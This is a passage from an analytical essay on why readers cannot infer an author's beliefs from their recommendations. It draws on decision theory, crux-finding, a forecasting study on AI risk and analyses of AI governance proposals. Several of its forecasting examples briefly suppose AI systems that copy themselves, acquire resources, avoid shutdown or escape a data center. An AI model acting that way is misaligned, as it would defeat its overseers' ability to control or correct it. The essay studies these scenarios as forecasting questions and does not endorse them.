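Baccelli explains that this redescription doesn't work well with Savage's own method, which requires people to rank every combination of states and outcomes. Mr. Smith would have to consider an option that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. The redescription also makes state-independent utility true by definition, when it was meant to be an assumption that could turn out false. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, quotes Savage as admitting that the problem was serious but saying he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

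### When the problem is harmless

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes an early view that state-independent utility is only a convenient way of writing down someone's preferences, and that nothing better is needed. On this view, the probabilities that come with it may not be the person's real beliefs, but they predict the person's choices between bets just as well. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that a theory of choice can do without separate probabilities. They drop Savage's requirement that bets give a consistent ranking of how likely events are, and their theory can still describe how people respond to new information.

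This view is correct about prediction within a fixed set of choices. A campaigner who only wants to know whether Ana and Ben would support the partial pauses above needs to know the condition 2a > b, but not why it holds.

Tsakas replies that we often want to know people's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their choices. An investor may ask a property expert about future house prices to decide what to buy. A researcher may want to know whether Democrats and Republicans expect different election results or just like betting on their own candidates.

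The same is true of plans. Guessing that Ana shares Ben's estimate could badly mislead someone who treats her as an expert and wants to learn from her how dangerous AI is, or someone looking for an argument that would change her mind.

### Asking about choices that nobody faces

One solution is to ask people to suppose that the odds are known. Drèze helped make the case for this in a survey of the field with Rustichini. They conclude that observable choices don't identify people's probabilities when the outcome is outside their control, and suggest using hypothetical preferences as well.

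Mr. Smith, for example, could compare a 30% chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" with a 40% chance of "$100 and the operation has failed", with the remaining odds also specified. Because the question gives him the odds, his own forecast doesn't affect his answer. Enough such answers would show how much money is worth to him if the operation succeeds and if it fails, and the observer could then work out his beliefs from his ordinary bets.

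Asking Ana and Ben whether they would pause if the chance of disaster were known to be 20% would show that their thresholds differ. Ana would say yes because her threshold is about 5%, and Ben would say no because his is about 33%.

But such answers aren't really choices because, as Baccelli points out, nobody gets to choose between situations in which they believe different things. People can only choose what to do given what they believe, so we have to rely on what they say they would prefer. Baccelli thinks any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way, which is a problem for economists who wanted to study choices because they didn't trust what people say.

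### Betting on something else

Tsakas's remedy uses ordinary bets about a different question. In his example, an illness has left a man paralyzed, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. Suppose she would pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money were worth the same to her either way, this would mean she saw a 10% chance that he would stay paralyzed and a 90% chance that he would recover. But she would enjoy money much more if he could enjoy it with her, so she may think recovery much less likely than that.

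Now suppose the husband joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which he gets. Tsakas calls his treatment a *proxy*. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no further reason to care which treatment he had. If she bets on whether he had the drug, and the bet can pay only if he recovers, her choice therefore reveals how likely she really thinks it is that he had the drug, given that he recovered. A bet that can pay only if he stays paralyzed reveals the same belief given that he stayed paralyzed.

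Suppose these bets show that she would think it 80% likely that he had the drug if he recovered, and 40% likely if he didn't. Let r be her overall probability that he will recover in the trial. Since the chance that he gets the drug is 50%,

0.8 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.5,

so r is 25%. This gives the probability of every combination.

| | Recovers | Stays paralyzed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20% | 30% | 50% |
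| Placebo | 5% | 45% | 50% |

The placebo has no effect, so she believes he is as likely to recover without the trial as he is with the placebo. That probability is 5% out of 50%, or 10%, whereas the probability inferred from the insurance was 90%. Both results fit only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he doesn't.

The method has its own assumptions. The wife must accept the stated odds and not care about the treatment for its own sake, as she might if the drug had side effects. She must also think that the drug changes her husband's chances, since otherwise the two bets would give the same answer and r could be anything. Her choices can't confirm all of these assumptions. Tsakas claims that an experimenter can look for a proxy that makes them believable, whereas nobody would believe that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

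Instead of using a drug trial, an experimenter could have the wife hear a prediction that her husband will recover, from a doctor who has a known 50% chance of being a charlatan. Something similar would probably work for many questions about AI, such as whether a country will break an agreement. But the method would fail for extinction, because it requires a bet that is worth something to the person in every state, including the one in which everyone is dead.

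### Asking people what they expect

The same choices may fit many combinations of expectations and preferences, as the economist Charles Manski observed in a 2004 article on measuring expectations. Economists had long been wary of what people say and preferred to infer their expectations from what they do. To get around the ambiguity, they assumed what people expected, often without much evidence. Manski proposed asking people directly for the percentage chance of events that matter to them, such as losing a job, and combining the answers with data on their choices.

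Manski wanted to know people's expectations partly to make better predictions. If a policy changes what people expect, we need to know their old expectations to predict how they will react, so being unable to infer beliefs from choices is not always harmless.

The usual reason for preferring bets to direct answers is that a bettor stands to lose by misstating their beliefs. That is an advantage when the prize is worth the same in every state. When it isn't, an honest bet can be more misleading than an honest answer. The expert on foreign politics had no reason to lie, and would have given a correct forecast if asked.

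### When people make mistakes

Unlike the perfectly consistent people described so far, real people are inconsistent, which makes it even harder to infer what they want and believe. Computer scientists study a version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that earn a given reward. In the inverse problem, the system observes someone's actions and tries to infer the reward they are pursuing.

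In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many different rewards can explain a person's behavior, even if the observer knows how actions lead to outcomes and the person always acts optimally. For example, any behavior is optimal for someone to whom nothing matters, because every action is equally good. They proposed ways to choose between the possible rewards, such as favoring those that make the person's actions clearly better than the alternatives.

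In a 2018 paper on people who don't act optimally, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treated behavior as the product of a person's goals and the way the person pursues them. Someone who always takes the best route to a goal behaves just like someone who has the opposite goal and always takes the worst route. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that explanations like the second can be about as simple as the correct one, so a preference for simplicity isn't enough to rule them out. An observer also has to assume something about which of a person's actions are mistakes.

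Readers of plans make such assumptions too. Mia might have the same forecast and values as Ana but ignore any danger with a probability below 15%. What we infer about her values depends on whether we call that a mistake or a reasonable attitude to risk, and we can't tell which it is from her recommendation.

### How much ordinary choices tell us in practice

A statistician can make the problem easier by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state and that people's mistakes follow a simple pattern. Helzner made both assumptions in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (July 2026), a study of simulated choices. The agents were more likely to pick an option if its expected utility was higher, which researchers also often assume in inverse reinforcement learning. Helzner generated each agent's beliefs, utilities and reliability at random, so some agents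 nearly always picked the best option while others chose almost at random. Helzner then tested whether a statistical model could recover all three from the agent's choices.

The model estimated reliability quite well but could barely separate beliefs from utilities. An agent may find an option attractive because it expects a good outcome or because it cares a great deal about a moderately likely one, and its choices mostly show how attractive the option is overall. Separating the two was mathematically possible in this small example, unlike in the one with Ana and Ben, but the choices provided only weak evidence.

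Helzner then added choices between lotteries with known odds. Beliefs don't affect these choices, so enough of them, with sufficiently varied lotteries, would determine the agent's utilities. Across 100 simulations, Helzner compared 50 ordinary choices with a mixture of 25 ordinary choices and 25 lottery choices. The mixture narrowed the range of plausible utilities by only about 0.8%, and the average error hardly changed. The lotteries were not designed to be as informative as possible, so a better selection might have helped more. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a few well-chosen questions will be enough.

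The study also included real choices by two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 300 choices in each condition. More choices of the same kind could not have revealed the models' beliefs, because the 30 items they chose between allowed at most 29 independent comparisons, while the statistical model used at least 64 unknown numbers to describe beliefs.

### Two differences between bets and plans

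Someone reading a plan has much less to work with than any of these observers. The identification problem assumes that we know how a person would rank every option, but a plan usually gives a single choice. With a full ranking, we could work out that Ana and Ben both support a measure exactly when 2a > b. If we know only that they support a full pause, we can conclude that p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, but not whether it is slightly greater or a thousand times greater. If they also accepted the partial pause that averts 30% of the loss and rejected the one that averts 20%, we would know that p × L was between about 1.7 and 2.5 times (1 − p) × C. But plans seldom include the measures their authors rejected or how close those decisions were.

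Unlike a bet, a plan usually comes with reasons. If Ana writes that she puts the chance of disaster at 10%, and that is her real estimate, readers don't have to infer it and can use her recommendation to learn about her values instead. For a pause to make sense to her at those odds, she must think disaster is more than nine times as bad as delay.

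## Why a belief behind a plan may not be a crux

Suppose Ana sincerely published everything she believes about AI. Readers still wouldn't know which of those beliefs would have to change before she stopped recommending a pause. A belief is a crux if changing it would change what she recommends, and her plan shows only what she recommends given her current beliefs.

### What counts as a crux

CFAR calls its exercise for finding cruxes *double crux*. In its example, two people argue about claim A, that middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. B is a crux for the supporter if learning that it was false would be enough to make them reject A, and for the opponent if learning that it was true would be enough to make them accept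 A. If both hold, B is a double crux.

In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts the exercise as a success when both people accept the same if-then statements. They might agree that schools should have uniforms if and only if uniforms prevent bullying. They can then look for evidence about whether uniforms prevent it.

A list of someone's beliefs doesn't include these if-then statements. Suppose Rosa and Sam both recommend guarding model weights, and both believe that criminals and China would otherwise steal them. They agree about the cost of security and the harm each thief would do. But Rosa would pay for security only if it prevented both harms, while Sam would pay for it to prevent either one. If they learned that criminals couldn't use a stolen model, Rosa would drop the recommendation and Sam would keep it. The belief about criminals is a crux for her but not for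 him, although they hold the same beliefs and recommend the same thing.

### Distance from a threshold

The toy rule for pausing specifies how an author's estimates combine, so we can work out the cruxes exactly. Tom and Ida share Ana's view that disaster is 18 times as bad as delay. They therefore recommend a pause if the chance of disaster, p, is above 1/19, or about 5.3%. Tom puts p at 50% and Ida puts it at 6%, so both recommend a pause.

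Now suppose new research leads them both to lower their estimates by one percentage point. Tom, now at 49%, still recommends a pause, but Ida, now at 5%, recommends proceeding. Her recommendation is just as sensitive to the stakes, because at 6% she supports a pause only if disaster is more than 15.7 times as bad as delay. At 50%, Tom would support one if disaster were any worse than delay.

CFAR defines a crux by what would happen if a belief turned out to be false, but people usually revise a probability by degrees. Calling p a crux is therefore incomplete without saying how far p has to move. Tom's estimate is a crux if it falls from 50% to 5%, but not if it falls only to 40%. A critic with modest evidence should address Ida, even though Tom's 50% is a more tempting target.

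### Several reasons for one recommendation

Sam's recommendation to guard weights is overdetermined, meaning he has more reasons than he needs. Neither of his two reasons is a crux, although he would honestly give both if asked why.

CFAR allows for people who have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Such a person could give up any three of the eight and keep their recommendation, but would drop it after losing a fourth. None of the eight is a crux at the start, but each of the remaining five becomes one once three are gone. A critic who has refuted three may therefore seem to have achieved nothing, despite having made three of the four refutations needed to change the recommendation.

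People sometimes have more reasons for a position than they realize. Sabien imagines supporting school dress codes because they reduce distraction and weaken class divisions, then seeing clear evidence that they do neither. He might change his mind, or he might discover that he had other reasons he hadn't stated.

An opponent of a plan can be in a similar position. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose makes sense only if inspectors could catch cheating and leaders would sign it, so both beliefs are cruxes for a supporter. An opponent might agree that the treaty would be worthwhile if both were true, but think both are false. Persuading the opponent of just one wouldn't win their support, so neither is a crux for them. The two people therefore have no double crux, even though they agree on what would make the treaty worthwhile. If the opponent doubted only that inspectors could catch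 cheating, that belief would be a double crux.

### A whole plan and one of its measures

In *AI 2040*, the belief that China would keep an agreement is a crux for the joint slowdown but not for guarding data centers, which could stop a model from escaping even without an agreement. Similarly, Marsh's case for a chip registry doesn't depend on how he settles his doubts about SL5 data centers.

The same change in a forecast can also lead someone to drop one measure and keep another. Suppose Ida recommends safety audits as well as a pause, and thinks audits are worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. When her estimate falls to 5%, she drops the pause and keeps the audits. It is more useful to say which of her recommendations the research changed than to say that it refuted her plan or that the plan survived, either of which would be misleading.

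### An attempt to measure cruxes about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and tried to summarize each other's views on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

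The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the skeptics. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why their estimates stayed so far apart.

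The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into questions about whether an event would happen, in nearly all cases by 2030. Each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the participant's estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

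They ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about catastrophe. Let q be the probability of the event, p the person's current estimate of catastrophe, and p₁ and p₀ their estimates if the event does and doesn't happen. The value of information is

H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀),

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). H measures uncertainty. It is zero for someone who is sure of the answer and highest for someone at 50%.

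For example, someone whose estimate is 20% might think there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Their estimate would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of their uncertainty, yet Rosenberg and colleagues say this is similar to the reduction from the highly ranked questions for the concerned group.

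### Changing an estimate without changing a recommendation

The study measured what would change people's estimates of the risk, not what would change their recommendations. The person in the example would estimate the risk at far above 5.3% whichever answer they got. If they shared Tom and Ida's view of the stakes, they would recommend a pause either way.

Questions can rank differently on the two kinds of crux. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. Another question was whether there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work. Such a solution would lower the median estimate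 to 2%, but the question scored less than a third as high for informativeness because participants thought a solution unlikely.

Suppose an author with these estimates follows the toy rule, with a loss of 18 from disaster and a benefit of 1 from proceeding safely. At 6%, the author would still want a pause, so learning what the researchers think would not change the choice. At 2%, the author would proceed and be better off by 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 18, or 0.62. Only the question with the lower score therefore matters to the recommendation. The median participant gave the solution a 5% chance, so waiting for the answer before choosing would be worth about 0.03 to the author.

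One skeptic came close to calling the whole dispute irrelevant to policy, saying the response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were much too high. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. But the skeptic who made this argument didn't name a policy, and one with serious downsides would be harder to justify at 1% than at 25%. Under the toy rule, someone who would pause at 1% must think disaster is at least 99 times as bad as delay.

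The study could also have missed beliefs that matter only in combination. Several skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Suppose a skeptic thinks it would take five independent steps, each with a 25% chance, for a total chance of about 0.1%. If evidence showed that one step was certain, the total would rise to 0.4%. With two certain steps it would be 1.6%, and with three it would be 6.3%, enough to justify a pause at Tom and Ida's threshold. Any three steps together are therefore a crux, even though no single step is. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several events at once, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how the cruxes are related.

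### Unlikely changes and linked beliefs

Almost any belief is a crux if we let it change enough. The median skeptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the median skeptic gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so it ranked low in value of information. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags", and note that people call them cruxes in some other discussions of AI risk.

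A consistent person can also think it only so likely that they will change their mind, because their estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If a skeptic's estimate is 0.1% and they would recommend a pause only above 5.3%, they can expect at most about a 1.9% chance (0.1/5.3) of reaching that threshold. When asked what would change their mind, such a skeptic has to name something they think very unlikely, so doing that isn't necessarily evasive.

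Beliefs also tend to change together. A law on AI safety might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to make legislators act. Participants could have imagined that only the law changed, or considered everything they could infer from its passage. Rosenberg and colleagues think most did the latter. One concerned participant's estimate would fall to about 25% if humanity survived a year of 15% economic growth, because superintelligence would then almost certainly exist and wouldn't have killed everyone that year.

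The difference can determine whether a belief is a crux. Suppose a new law would by itself lower Ida's estimate from 6% to 5%, so she would no longer want a pause. If hearing that Congress had passed it also convinced her that the technology was more dangerous, her estimate might instead end up at 7%. Someone proposing the law as a substitute for a pause needs the 5% figure, while someone predicting her reaction to the news needs the 7% figure.

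### What would change one person and what divides two

A belief can explain most of a disagreement without being a crux for both people. Suppose Tom wants a pause and Mia wants to proceed. Mia puts the chance of disaster at 10% and thinks a disaster would be only five times as bad as delay. The table shows what Tom would recommend if he adopted each of these views on its own.

| Author | p | L/C | Left side divided by right side | Recommendation |
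|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 50% | 18 | 18 | Pause |
| Tom with Mia's forecast | 10% | 18 | 2 | Pause |
| Tom with Mia's stakes | 50% | 5 | 5 | Pause |
| Mia | 10% | 5 | about 0.56 | Proceed |

Tom's case for a pause is about 32 times as strong as Mia's. Their different forecasts account for a factor of 9 and their different views of the stakes for a factor of 3.6, so the forecasts explain more of the disagreement. But Tom would still recommend a pause if he accepted Mia's forecast, while Mia would change her recommendation if she accepted either his forecast or his view of the stakes.

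Rosenberg and colleagues used a separate measure, *value of discrimination*, for how much answering a question would narrow the gap between two people's estimates. The question that scored best on this measure was whether independent evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Blake, the alias of a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%. If the evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so they would disagree more. If the evaluators didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. On average, the gap would narrow by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

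Even this small effect depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the finding is. He gave it a 15% chance and she gave it 31.5%, and the researchers used a figure in between. If Blake and Yael had agreed on the probability, the average gap after the answer would have been the same as the gap before it.

Resolving a strong crux for one person can also be expected to widen that person's disagreement with someone else. Riley's estimate was 30%, and it would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their own estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic at almost zero, wouldn't move either way. She also thought the researchers were much less likely to halve their estimates than Riley did. Averaging Claire's and Riley's probabilities therefore gives more weight than Riley did to the outcome in which Riley becomes more worried, so the expected gap between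 them grows.

Much writing about AI disputes looks for what divides people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree about how well benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, track progress towards human-level AI. This helps explain their timelines, but either might still recommend the same things if he changed his mind about benchmarks.

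*Why They Disagree* (2025) uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to look for the crux of each debate about AI risk. It concludes that the disagreements are mainly about causes and predictions rather than morality, and interprets the Forecasting Research Institute's study in the same way. But the institute asked people for probabilities, so its study was unlikely to reveal differences in values.

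### Whether people can name their own cruxes

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with co-authors from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether language models can identify cruxes. It asked eight models to propose questions that would help forecast 293 events, and scored each question by how far prices on a prediction market moved when its answer became known. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Like the 2024 study, *CruxBench* measured changes in probabilities, not in recommendations.

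In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same event many times and looked for the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. When models tried to name these cruxes in advance, their answers matched less often than a random shuffle would have. Examining a single forecast helped, but typically left many of the cruxes unidentified. Two forecasts could also reach the same conclusion from opposite beliefs. For example, both might favor a bet on oil, one because demand would keep growing and the other because supply would shrink even faster than demand.

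These results don't transfer directly to people, partly because Reber and colleagues count a question as a crux only if a model's forecasts differ on it. Under CFAR's definition, a belief that someone holds firmly and never changes can still be a crux.

But the 2023 participants had trouble predicting their own reactions too. After about ten minutes on the question, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe if AI killed people in two separate events was 37%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, so such deaths had gone from an alarming sign to a mildly reassuring one. The group also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six said this was because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI.

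## Methods for reading assumptions out of published documents

The Forecasting Research Institute could question its participants for eight weeks, but most readers of a plan have only the document. Researchers have been developing ways to find assumptions in documents since at least the 1970s.

In *Structure of Decision* (1976), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and several colleagues drew *cognitive maps* of politicians' arguments from archival records, such as those of a British government committee that discussed policy on Persia in 1918. Each point on a map is something the politician mentioned, and each arrow is a claim that one thing affects another. A plus sign on an arrow means an increase in the first thing increases the second, and a minus sign means it reduces the second. Multiplying the signs along a series of arrows shows whether an increase in the first thing indirectly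 increases or reduces the last.

Suppose someone writes that a pause in AI development would give alignment researchers more time, making disaster less likely, but would also let a rival catch up, making disaster more likely. A causal map of this argument has two paths from the pause to disaster, and each link is marked plus if the cause increases the effect or minus if it decreases it. The path through research time has one plus and one minus, so it reduces the danger, while the path through the rival has two pluses, so it increases the danger. The map shows that the writer sees a consideration on each side, but not which one they think is stronger, so two people with the same map could recommend opposite things.

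The method also assumes that politicians judge a policy by the sum of its effects, according to a review of Axelrod's book posted by VVSOR (2020), the Dutch society for statistics and operations research. Häggström's view that nobody should build superintelligence without most people's consent would be hard to draw on such a map, because it isn't about an effect. *Conceptual Structure of Social Disputes* (Homer-Dixon, 2014) describes newer maps that give each concept an emotional value, so they record some of what a person cares about as well as their beliefs about cause and effect.

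### Load-bearing assumptions

RAND developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army around the end of the Cold War to protect an organization's existing plan from surprises, rather than to work out what anyone believes. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies the plan. It calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption proved false, which is close to the definition of a crux.

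Analysts look for important assumptions in an organization's documents and behavior, and in interviews, then work out which could fail. For each one, they choose warning signs to watch for, actions that would make failure less likely, and preparations in case it fails anyway. A treaty between the US and China, for example, might depend on inspectors being able to find hidden data centers. Discovering one that inspectors had missed for years would be a warning sign. Governments could pay for better inspections and agree in advance what to do if inspections failed.

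Dewar writes in the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* that planners were often amazed by the assumptions this method found in their own plans. In late 2000, a manufacturing company's plans seemed to depend on the economy continuing to boom. When Dewar's team suggested this, the head of planning was taken aback but agreed that it would be prudent to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so. A plan can therefore depend on an assumption that its author has never considered, so the assumptions found in a plan are not necessarily its author's beliefs.

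Dewar and his RAND colleagues also found the method less useful for plans that were tentative or ignored limits on resources, because these were less likely to reveal the assumptions behind hard trade-offs. This is a problem for AI plans, which rarely include a budget. An author who recommends audits, alignment research and secure data centers, but doesn't say which to give up if money runs short, reveals little about which danger worries them most.

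### Four questions about five proposals

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have designed a method specifically for AI policy. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, begin by asking four questions about a proposal: why govern AI, what to govern, who should do it, and how. (The lead author is Mina Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.)

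They then combine the answers to find the conditions under which the proposal would work. SB 1047, the California bill that Dean Ball opposed, would have required developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance. The auditors are part of the answer to "who", and the audits are part of the answer to "how". Together, these give one condition, that enough auditors have the skills and access to do the job. The answer to "why" was partly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and comparing the audits with that aim gives another condition, that audits make developers safer.

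Narayanan and colleagues applied this method to five American proposals:

- **OpenAI's approach:** an October 2023 statement of how the company handles risks from its most advanced models.
- **A civil society proposal:** AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), which the institute wrote with two other advocacy groups, and which concentrates on consumer protection and competition.
- **An academic proposal:** a paper by 24 researchers from universities, companies and think tanks, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*.
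- **SB 1047:** the state bill, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024.
- **A federal framework:** a short document from April 2024 in which four US senators proposed ways to stop AI from helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

The five proposals overlapped more in the institutions they depended on than in the techniques. All five depended on safety standards and on developers sharing information with others. Four depended on the government having enough technical skill, four on independent auditors being able to do their work, and four on developers being able to put general guidance into practice. Only two or three depended on each of several techniques, including watermarking AI-generated content, tracing harms back to an AI system, monitoring compute and preventing the theft of models.

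Narayanan and colleagues suggest that policymakers start with the conditions that many proposals share, for example by funding better ways for developers to report to the government. They point out that some of these conditions don't hold yet, since independent auditing of AI is still underdeveloped. Working on them makes sense for the same reason that choosing a robust recommendation does, since the work would be useful whichever proposal a government later adopted.

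### Why a proposal might not mention theft

According to Narayanan and colleagues, the OpenAI, state and federal proposals all depend on being able to prevent the theft of AI models, while the civil society and academic proposals don't address the question. They suggest two explanations for the omission. The writers of those two proposals may not consider preventing theft essential to governing AI, or they may consider it important but expect the problem to remain unsolved for a long time.

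An author who doesn't mention the theft of model weights may think it unimportant, or may think it important but unsolved. Someone with the first belief would spend nothing on preventing theft, while someone with the second might fund research and oppose training dangerous models in the meantime. A reader can't tell from the omission alone which policy the author would support.

A third explanation is that the reader missed something, and this is the correct one for the academic proposal. Anderljung and colleagues warn that well-resourced adversaries may try to steal models, possibly even before release. They suggest that the government could require developers to have enough security against theft to get a license. They also recommend that a developer who finds a model too dangerous to release should protect it from theft and consider deleting it. By CSET's method, their proposal depends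 on preventing theft too.

That leaves only the civil society proposal, which doesn't mention the theft of models. It is mostly about how companies use their own models, for example to discriminate or conduct surveillance, so CSET's first explanation seems more likely than its second, though this is still a guess. CSET's mistake has little effect on its main findings, but if careful researchers can miss several passages in one of only five documents, readers should be slow to infer a belief from an omission.

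### Why conditions for success are not beliefs

Narayanan and colleagues define assumptions in their introduction as conditions that a proposal "presumes to be true", but in their analysis as conditions that must be true for the proposal to be effective. The definitions differ when an author recommends a proposal they think is unlikely to succeed, because it may depend on conditions the author does not presume to be true.

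Suppose mandatory audits would cost 1, and would avert a loss of 10 if there were enough competent auditors. An author who thought there was only a 20% chance of that would still expect a net benefit of

0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.

An author who thinks audits are worth trying if their chance of success is above 10% could recommend them while expecting them to fail. A reader who knew the costs and benefits could infer from the recommendation only that the author put the chance above 10%. In a real case, Scher and colleagues propose a treaty while acknowledging that the political will for it doesn't exist.

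An author may also expect a plan to create the conditions it needs. For example, a law requiring audits would give people a reason to become auditors. Narayanan and colleagues concede in a note that it is unclear whether the people behind the proposals thought the conditions already held or would hold later.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Narayanan and colleagues interpret this as an assumption that developers can do so. But someone who doubted it might also support the requirement, because it would bar developers from training models they couldn't shut down.

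Readers can also easily mistake the subject of a document for its author's view of what matters. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's statement reflects an assumption that industry should do most of the oversight, because it covers only the company's own actions, though they add that OpenAI may have meant to set an example for other companies. But OpenAI wrote the statement because the British government had asked AI companies for voluntary commitments before a summit, so it described what OpenAI itself would do. A few months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that he supported a new agency to license the most capable models.

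Some proposals don't have a single set of beliefs behind them. Legislators revised SB 1047 as companies and campaigners argued over it. Anderljung and colleagues list several uncertainties and say they disagree on some points. Their paper mostly uses "frontier AI" to mean models that might threaten public safety, but some of them would prefer the term to cover any attempt to develop new and broad capabilities.

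CSET's method is mainly meant for deciding whether a proposal would work, and it is better suited to that than to identifying the author's beliefs. To judge a proposal, a policymaker needs to know whether there are enough auditors, not whether the author thought so. The answers to "why govern" are also incomplete. The four senators wanted to reduce the risk from weapons without harming innovation, but this goal doesn't show how much innovation they would give up if they had to choose.

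### Extracting premises with language models

In *Why They Disagree* (first posted in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong try to recover people's reasoning as well as the conditions under which their proposals would work. They used episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast's long interviews cover many sides of the debate about AI.

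Language models did most of the reading. They first summarized what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. DeepSeek and Claude then separately identified the guest's conclusions and the premises supporting each one. They labeled each premise by type and by whether the guest had stated it or left it implicit. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced a final one.

This gave 1,943 conclusions, most of them based on a chain of four to seven premises. The arguments for 76% of the conclusions had at least one implicit premise. The table shows how often each type of premise was implicit, with invented examples from the debate about weight security.

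| Type of premise | Example | Share implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | It would be wrong to risk a pandemic for faster progress | 42.5% |
| Definition | A leak by an employee counts as theft | 39.7% |
| Cause | Stolen weights would make cyberattacks easier | 32.3% |
| Current or past fact | Hackers have stolen valuable software before | 9.1% |
| Forecast | Models will soon be able to help design viruses | 4.9% |

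To check the method, two doctoral students read 30 of the summaries, extracted the arguments themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. In the first round, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains. After the researchers improved the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. They found one missing conclusion and no invented content.

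This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. It is weaker evidence that they can extract them from an interview, because models also wrote the summaries and the students didn't check these against the transcripts. The students had also seen the same 30 summaries in the first round, and it is easier to accept a reasonable version of someone's argument than to arrive at it independently. One student had identified a point about inequality as a separate conclusion, while the models had treated it as a premise of something else. The student thought this difference was reasonable, which suggests that there is often no single correct way to break up an argument.

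### The missing values

Koçak and colleagues think that speakers leave out evaluations and definitions because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that these are obvious or widely shared. Missing evaluations cause the most trouble for anyone interpreting a plan. Readers can't separate an author's beliefs from the author's values using choices alone, so they need other evidence of those values. The text is the natural place to look, but values are what speakers most often leave out.

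The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a premise counted as implicit only if the models judged that the argument needed it. Models with a different standard for a complete argument would have produced different figures. People may also state their values more often in a written plan than in conversation. Even on the podcast, guests stated more than half of the evaluations that the models identified.

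However, a stated value may not be enough. In this study, an evaluation judges something to be good, bad, desirable or undesirable. Ana, Ben and Mia would all agree that a disaster would be terrible, but they disagree about how much worse it would be than delay, and we need those numbers to interpret their recommendations. Even a method that correctly recovered every such evaluation could make the three look identical.

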